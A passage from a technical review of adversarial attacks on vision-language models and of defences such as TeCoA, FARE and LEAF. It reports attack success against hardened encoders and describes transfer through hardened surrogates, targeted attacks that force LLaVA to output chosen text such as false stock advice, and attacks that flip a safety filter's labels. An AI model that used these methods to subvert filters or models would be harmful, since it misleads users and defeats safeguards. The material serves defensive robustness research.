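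Attackers prefer pictures, probably because an attack can crop a picture or match it patch by patch, which it can't do with a caption.

None of these six attacks has a push term, but this is limited evidence against using one, because the term may have been left out without being tested. Wu and colleagues' 25-point gain came from a caption target, and some of it may be due to the modality gap, which doesn't arise when the target is a picture. But on the GPT-6 models, even M-Attack-V2 fails on 39% to 48% of 1,000 pairs. A push could help if the model still describes the original scene in many of those cases. If it describes something that is neither the original nor the target, the attack needs a better pull.

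## Defences that make embeddings harder to move

Every attack described so far relies on small pixel changes moving the embedding a long way. The most thoroughly tested defence, adversarial fine-tuning, reduces this movement by continuing to train a finished encoder, such as CLIP's, on adversarial images. Mądry and colleagues had earlier trained classifiers in a similar way.

Each round of training has two steps. The inner step holds the weights fixed and uses PGD to find the perturbation that raises some loss L the most. The outer step holds the resulting images fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the same loss:

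minimise over φ: Σᵢ max L(φ, zᵢ), where ‖zᵢ − xᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here φ is the image encoder and zᵢ is an adversarial version of the training image xᵢ. Training needs new adversarial images in every round, because a perturbation that worked on the old weights may fail on the new ones.

### TeCoA: keeping the right caption ahead

Mao and colleagues published the first version for CLIP, called TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), in 2023. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, write its loss as

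L = −log [ exp cos(φ(z), g(t_y)) / Σₖ exp cos(φ(z), g(tₖ)) ]

where g is the text encoder, tₖ is a caption such as "a photo of a" followed by the name of class k, and t_y is the caption for the correct class. The classes are those of ImageNet. The inner step is a caption push with a softmax, like the one that Zheng and colleagues later used as an attack. The outer step trains the encoder to keep the correct caption ahead of the others. According to the survey *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), this was the first method to preserve the match between images and captions, which ordinary adversarial training destroys.

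The original TeCoA used only two PGD steps and a budget of 1/255. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) reports that ten steps and a different optimiser give better results, and recent comparisons use these settings.

Schlarmann and colleagues identify two faults in the loss. It protects only the image's position relative to the ImageNet captions, so fine-tuning can distort embeddings in ways that matter for other subjects. It also ignores the embedding's length. The encoder could double the length of one embedding and halve that of another without changing any cosine. LLaVA's projector receives embeddings that have not been normalized, so these changes reach the language model.

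### FARE: a push loss inside the training loop

Schlarmann and colleagues proposed FARE (Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings), which uses no labels or captions. Its loss for an image x is

L(φ, x) = max ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖², where ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε

and φ₀ is a frozen copy of the original encoder. The inner maximisation is an image push, written as a squared distance. When training begins, φ and φ₀ are identical, so the search is exactly the one an attacker with full access would run. The outer step then changes the weights to bring φ(z) back to φ₀(x). Two passes over ImageNet with ten PGD steps per image are enough, at about 0.2% of the cost of CLIP's original training.

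Training against a push also limits every pull. Suppose no perturbation within the budget can move the embedding further than ρ from φ₀(x). By the triangle inequality, for any target embedding r,

‖φ(z) − r‖ ≥ ‖φ₀(x) − r‖ − ρ

Suppose ρ, the farthest a perturbation can move an image's embedding, is 3 units. If the target is 10 units away, the attacker can't get the embedding closer than 7 units to it. The defender doesn't need to know which target the attacker will choose. But PGD only estimates ρ, and a stronger attack may find a perturbation that moves the embedding farther than any found during training.

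The clean image also lies within the budget, so the loss keeps its new embedding close to the old one. A hardened encoder can therefore replace the original inside LLaVA without any retraining of the projector or the language model. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that an image's cosine similarity to any caption changes by at most

2 ‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖ / ‖φ₀(x)‖

If the embedding has length 10 and moves by 0.5, its cosine similarity to any other embedding changes by at most 0.1. This limit is loose for CLIP, where a genuine match scores only about 0.3, so the experiments matter more than the theorem.

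### The price in clean accuracy

Schlarmann and colleagues hardened CLIP ViT-L/14 with both methods, at training budgets of 2 and 4 out of 255, then attacked the hardened encoders with full access to their weights. The attack on LLaVA 1.5 ran through the whole model and used the correct answers. Each pair of numbers below gives the result on clean images, then the result under an attack with a budget of 4. The classification column averages 13 datasets not used in fine-tuning.

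| Encoder | Classification | LLaVA captions (CIDEr) | LLaVA on VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1% / 0.0% | 115.5 / 3.1 | 74.5% / 0.0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 2 | 60.0% / 27.0% | 98.4 / 30.3 | 66.9% / 21.8% |
| FARE, trained at 2 | 67.0% / 20.5% | 109.9 / 31.0 | 71.7% / 23.0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4 | 54.2% / 31.9% | 88.3 / 35.3 | 63.2% / 31.7% |
| FARE, trained at 4 | 61.1% / 32.4% | 102.4 / 40.9 | 68.3% / 30.5% |

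FARE's main advantage is on clean images. Under attack, the two methods are close on classification and VQAv2 when trained at 4, and FARE does better on captions. Hardening prevents total failure, but even the best encoder in the table loses about half of its classification accuracy and 60% of its caption score.

Clean accuracy fell much more on some subjects than on others. With FARE trained at 4, it fell from 99.3% to 96.0% on a set of everyday objects and animals, but from 62.6% to 18.3% on satellite images. LLaVA's accuracy on questions about writing in photographs fell from 37.1% to 27.6%. LLaVA also reported absent objects more often, and its score on POPE, a test for this error, dropped from 84.5 to 76.3. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) found that robust CLIP models did worse than ordinary CLIP on difficult natural images in most cases.

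Larger encoders may lose less clean accuracy when trained with FARE. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, applied it to a ViT-H/14 encoder with a training budget of 2. Clean accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 77.2% to 76.8%, and accuracy under attack at the same budget was 48.4%. However, testing on ImageNet makes FARE look better because it also trains on ImageNet's images. The still larger ViT-g/14 lost 4 points, which Abad Rocamora and colleagues think may be due to a smaller training batch.

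### Where the protection runs out

Protection weakens quickly when an attack exceeds the training budget. The FARE encoder trained with a budget of 2 classified 43.1% of images correctly under an attack with the same budget, but only 20.5% under an attack with a budget of 4. Attacks on commercial models usually have a budget of 16, four times the larger of FARE's two training budgets.

Protection also depends on which features the defence trains. FARE trains CLIP's class-token embedding, but LLaVA reads the patch tokens, which gain protection only through the layers they share with the class token. Mei and colleagues attacked the patch tokens of a LLaVA model whose FARE encoder was trained at a budget of 4. At an attack budget of 8, the model's caption score fell from 102.4 to 48.6. The larger budget and the different features probably both contributed, but the test doesn't separate their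 effects.

Images that Mei and colleagues computed on the TeCoA encoder, without using the victim's encoder, lowered the same model's score even further, to 25.1. OpenFlamingo, another vision-language model, showed the same pattern with the FARE encoder, scoring 36.4 under the attack on its own encoder and 22.6 under images made on TeCoA. The direct attack on FARE must therefore have missed stronger perturbations within its budget, so a score under attack is only an upper limit on robustness, even when the attacker has all the weights.

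Images made on an ordinary surrogate do much less damage to a hardened model. Those that Mei and colleagues made on standard CLIP left the hardened LLaVA's score at 100.4. Schlarmann and colleagues likewise found that images made for LLaVA with ordinary CLIP, at a budget of 4, stopped working when a hardened encoder replaced it. A hardened encoder is a good defence against attackers who use ordinary surrogates, but anyone can download a published hardened encoder and use it as the surrogate. Hardened surrogates also work better against models that have not adopted hardened encoders. At a budget of 16, images made on the FARE encoder cut MiniGPT-4's caption score from 96.7 to 8.9, while images made on ordinary CLIP cut it to 55.2.

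### Targeted attacks on hardened encoders

Most of these results measure how much accuracy is lost under untargeted attacks. Schlarmann and colleagues also tested targeted attacks, trying to make LLaVA produce each of six chosen sentences, such as false advice to sell stocks, for 25 different photographs. The attack ran for 10,000 iterations and counted as successful only if the reply contained the exact sentence.

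With the original encoder, all 150 attempts succeeded at budgets of both 2 and 4. None succeeded at a budget of 2 against any hardened encoder. At a budget of 4, 5 attempts succeeded against the TeCoA encoder trained at 2 and 3 against the FARE encoder trained at 2, but none succeeded against the encoders trained at 4. Zero successes in 150 attempts is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%.

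The exact-sentence rule also misses smaller effects. In one published example, LLaVA with the TeCoA encoder described a clean photograph as a yellow train at a station. After the attack, it described a yellow bus at a gas station, although the target sentence was about stocks. The attack therefore succeeded only as an untargeted attack. Because it optimised LLaVA's output text rather than the image embedding, the example provides little evidence of how far an attack could pull the embedding.

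Croce and colleagues tested such a pull on a filter that labels an image safe or unsafe according to the most similar image in a labelled collection, with a third class for doubtful cases. The attacker knew the encoder but not the collection, and pulled each image toward 16 images of the opposite class with a budget of 8.

| Encoder | Safe images: clean / attacked | Unsafe images: clean / attacked |
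|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 89.4% / 1.0% | 91.6% / 4.2% |
| FARE, trained at 4 | 88.6% / 50.6% | 92.2% / 75.0% |

The hardened encoder loses almost no accuracy here on clean images, and it still resists a large share of attacks at twice the budget used in its training. But pulling embeddings toward those of pictures changes the label of more than two in five safe images that the filter would otherwise get right. Croce and colleagues also tested an attack that pushes an image's embedding away from the original, using a budget of 4 and a search for photographs of the same landmark. Ordinary CLIP's performance fell nearly to zero, while the hardened encoders kept much of theirs.

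A defence can look strong because it makes gradients useless to PGD, even though perturbations that would work still exist. Croce and colleagues checked for this on another task, judging which pictures look alike. Running the attack for more iterations barely lowered the hardened encoders' accuracy, a gradient-free attack did no better than PGD-style attacks, and a large enough perturbation budget reduced accuracy to zero. These results suggest that the protection is real within its budget.

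### Later encoders

Most later methods keep the two-step loop and change what the encoder has to preserve. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that FARE matches the original encoder's features, PMG-AFT matches the original model's predictions, and AdvFLYP matches both. The paper's own method, TRAG, sets a limit for each image on how far its features may drift, based on how the original text encoder responds near them. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) includes a FARE-like term that keeps adversarial features similar to the original clean ones, and swaps the finished encoder into LLaVA. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) changes the inner step instead. It computes the training images against richer descriptions, so that they don't depend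 on the exact wording of one caption.

*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) introduced AdvFLYP, which trains on adversarial web images with their own captions, using a contrastive loss like CLIP's. On CLIP ViT-B/16, it reached 56.1% clean accuracy over 14 datasets and 33.6% under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, at a budget of 1. The same loss with ImageNet's class names brought no improvement, so the gain seems to come from the varied captions rather than the loss. These percentages can't be compared with FARE's, because the encoder is smaller and the budget is 1 instead of the 4 in the table above.

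Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, argue that staying close to CLIP's original embeddings is what limits these methods. They use AdvXL encoders, whose large-scale training on web pictures and captions included adversarial images throughout, and then train LLaVA's projector and language model to use the new embeddings. Under strong attacks, this approach scored an average of 28 CIDEr points higher on captioning and 11.7% higher in question-answering accuracy than CLIP-compatible encoders. Unlike FARE, it requires retraining the rest of the model.

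To choose encoders without using much compute, Malik and colleagues learned a single matrix that maps an encoder's vectors to CLIP's, then attacked the mapped encoder on classification at a budget of 1. AdvXL did well, and encoders hardened on ImageNet alone did poorly. Malik and colleagues conclude that training on captions matters as well as scale, but the encoders trained with captions had also seen far more data, so we can't tell from this comparison which of the two was responsible.

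They also trained LLaVA itself on adversarial images. With ordinary CLIP as the encoder, this made the model worse on both clean and adversarial images. With a robust encoder, it added 1.9 CIDEr points and 4.3% in question-answering accuracy. The failure with ordinary CLIP makes sense if the encoder was frozen and only the later parts were trained, because the projector and language model can't recover a dog from an image whose patch vectors have become those of a lamp.

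The gains for AdvFLYP and AdvXL are in accuracy under attack, so they don't show how often an attacker could still obtain a chosen caption.

### Recognisable images on robust encoders

Hardening also changes the images an attack produces when there is no limit on how much it can change the image. When Croce and colleagues repeated their grey-image experiment with a photograph as the target instead of a caption, ordinary CLIP again produced noise. On the hardened encoders, the optimisation recovered the photograph's subject, colours and layout, and sometimes small pieces of writing, although the embedding had only 640 numbers. Different random starts gave shifted or mirrored versions of the same scene. The images made from captions were less realistic. Croce and colleagues suspect that the modality gap is the cause. If so, hardening the image encoder doesn't close that gap.

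Ordinary encoders are sensitive to faint patterns that people don't notice. These patterns can move an embedding a long way within a budget of 8 out of 255, or about 3% per pixel. Adversarial training makes the encoder insensitive to them. The attacker then has to raise the similarity by drawing the target's visible features into the image, which is hard to do within that budget.

Croce and colleagues found independent support for this account in human judgements. In the NIGHTS test, people decide which of two pictures looks more like a third. An ordinary CLIP ViT-B/32 matched their choices 85.1% of the time, and the FARE version did so 91.1% of the time. This is one of the few tasks where hardening improves accuracy on clean images.

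The patterns that fool ordinary encoders are not arbitrary noise, though, since some also work on other encoders. Mei and colleagues made perturbations on one encoder and measured how far they moved the patch tokens of another. Perturbations made on FARE, a hardened encoder, moved ordinary CLIP's tokens a long way, while those made on CLIP hardly moved FARE's. This supports their explanation of why images made on hardened encoders transfer better.

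### Hardening the text encoder

Abad Rocamora and colleagues extended FARE to CLIP's text encoder with LEAF, a method that defends against changes to a few characters of a text. Its loss is the same squared distance, measured between the altered text's embedding and the original encoder's embedding of the intact text. Characters can't be adjusted in small steps as pixels can, so the inner search tries a space at 50 random positions, keeps the most damaging position, and then tries 50 random characters there. LEAF also rejects edits that create new English words, since these could change the text's meaning.

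Hardening the text encoder of a CLIP model that already had a FARE image encoder raised its accuracy at sorting news articles by topic from 44.5% to 63.2% when one character was changed. In a targeted test, the attacker changed two characters of an image-search query to bring it closer to an unrelated sentence. The right image came first for 30.7% of the altered queries with ordinary CLIP and 40.2% with both encoders hardened. For intact queries, the figure was about 49% on either model.

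Hardening the text encoder doesn't protect against altered images. When only that encoder was hardened, ImageNet accuracy under an image attack stayed at zero. In an image-to-text attack, the attacker writes the target caption and has no reason to misspell it, and LLaVA doesn't use CLIP's text encoder. Abad Rocamora and colleagues note that attacking the image and text together might still succeed against a model with both encoders hardened, but they did not test this.

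### Noise, random transformations and informed attackers

A defender who can't change the encoder can change the image before encoding it. Xie and colleagues found that adding Gaussian noise to their adversarial images moved UniDiffuser's captions back toward the original scene, though very faint noise did not. In one example, the caption again described a man with a fish instead of a kite. The strongest noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, or about 13 out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, which is more than the attack's own budget of 8. In the other example, an image of a small bird had been altered to be captioned as a skateboarder on a brick wall. Adding noise changed the caption to a squirrel hanging from a brick wall, which removed the skateboarder but did not restore the bird. Xie and colleagues give only these two examples and report no success rates or clean accuracy, so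 this is an observation about targeted attacks rather than a test of a defence.

The effect is less obvious than it looks. Near the adversarial image x, a linear approximation gives

f(x + η)ᵀt ≈ f(x)ᵀt + ηᵀ∇ₓ( f(x)ᵀt )

where η is the noise and t is the target embedding. Random noise has an average of zero, so the last term averages to zero and the similarity to the target should stay about the same. If noise reliably lowers it, the encoder must be strongly curved there, with the adversarial image on a narrow peak that random steps tend to leave.

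Malik and colleagues tested strong random image transformations on unhardened models. Performance under attack rose from near zero to a level comparable with that of robust models, with little loss on clean images. They call the attacker black-box, but it has the model's architecture, weights and gradients and lacks only knowledge of how the user transforms the image. The improvement was measured in task performance, so the result applies to untargeted attacks.

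An attacker who knows about the transformations can optimise for them by applying random ones at each step and averaging the gradient over several draws. M-Attack already does much the same with random crops, so its images should withstand a defence that crops at random, even if the attacker didn't expect one. An attacker can also optimise against purification, which cleans an image with a generative model before passing it on. The consensus defence of Akbarian and colleagues cut the success of targeted illusions to near zero, but an attacker who has the generative model can compute gradients through it or estimate them from its outputs.

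The evidence for fine-tuned encoders is stronger in this respect because the attackers in the direct tests by Schlarmann, Croce, Mei and their colleagues all had the hardened weights. The remaining accuracy was therefore measured against attackers who knew the defence, whereas the gains from random transformations were measured against one who did not. An attacker who knows about the random transformations can average over many draws, but this takes more computation at each step, so randomness may slow the attack even where it doesn't stop it.
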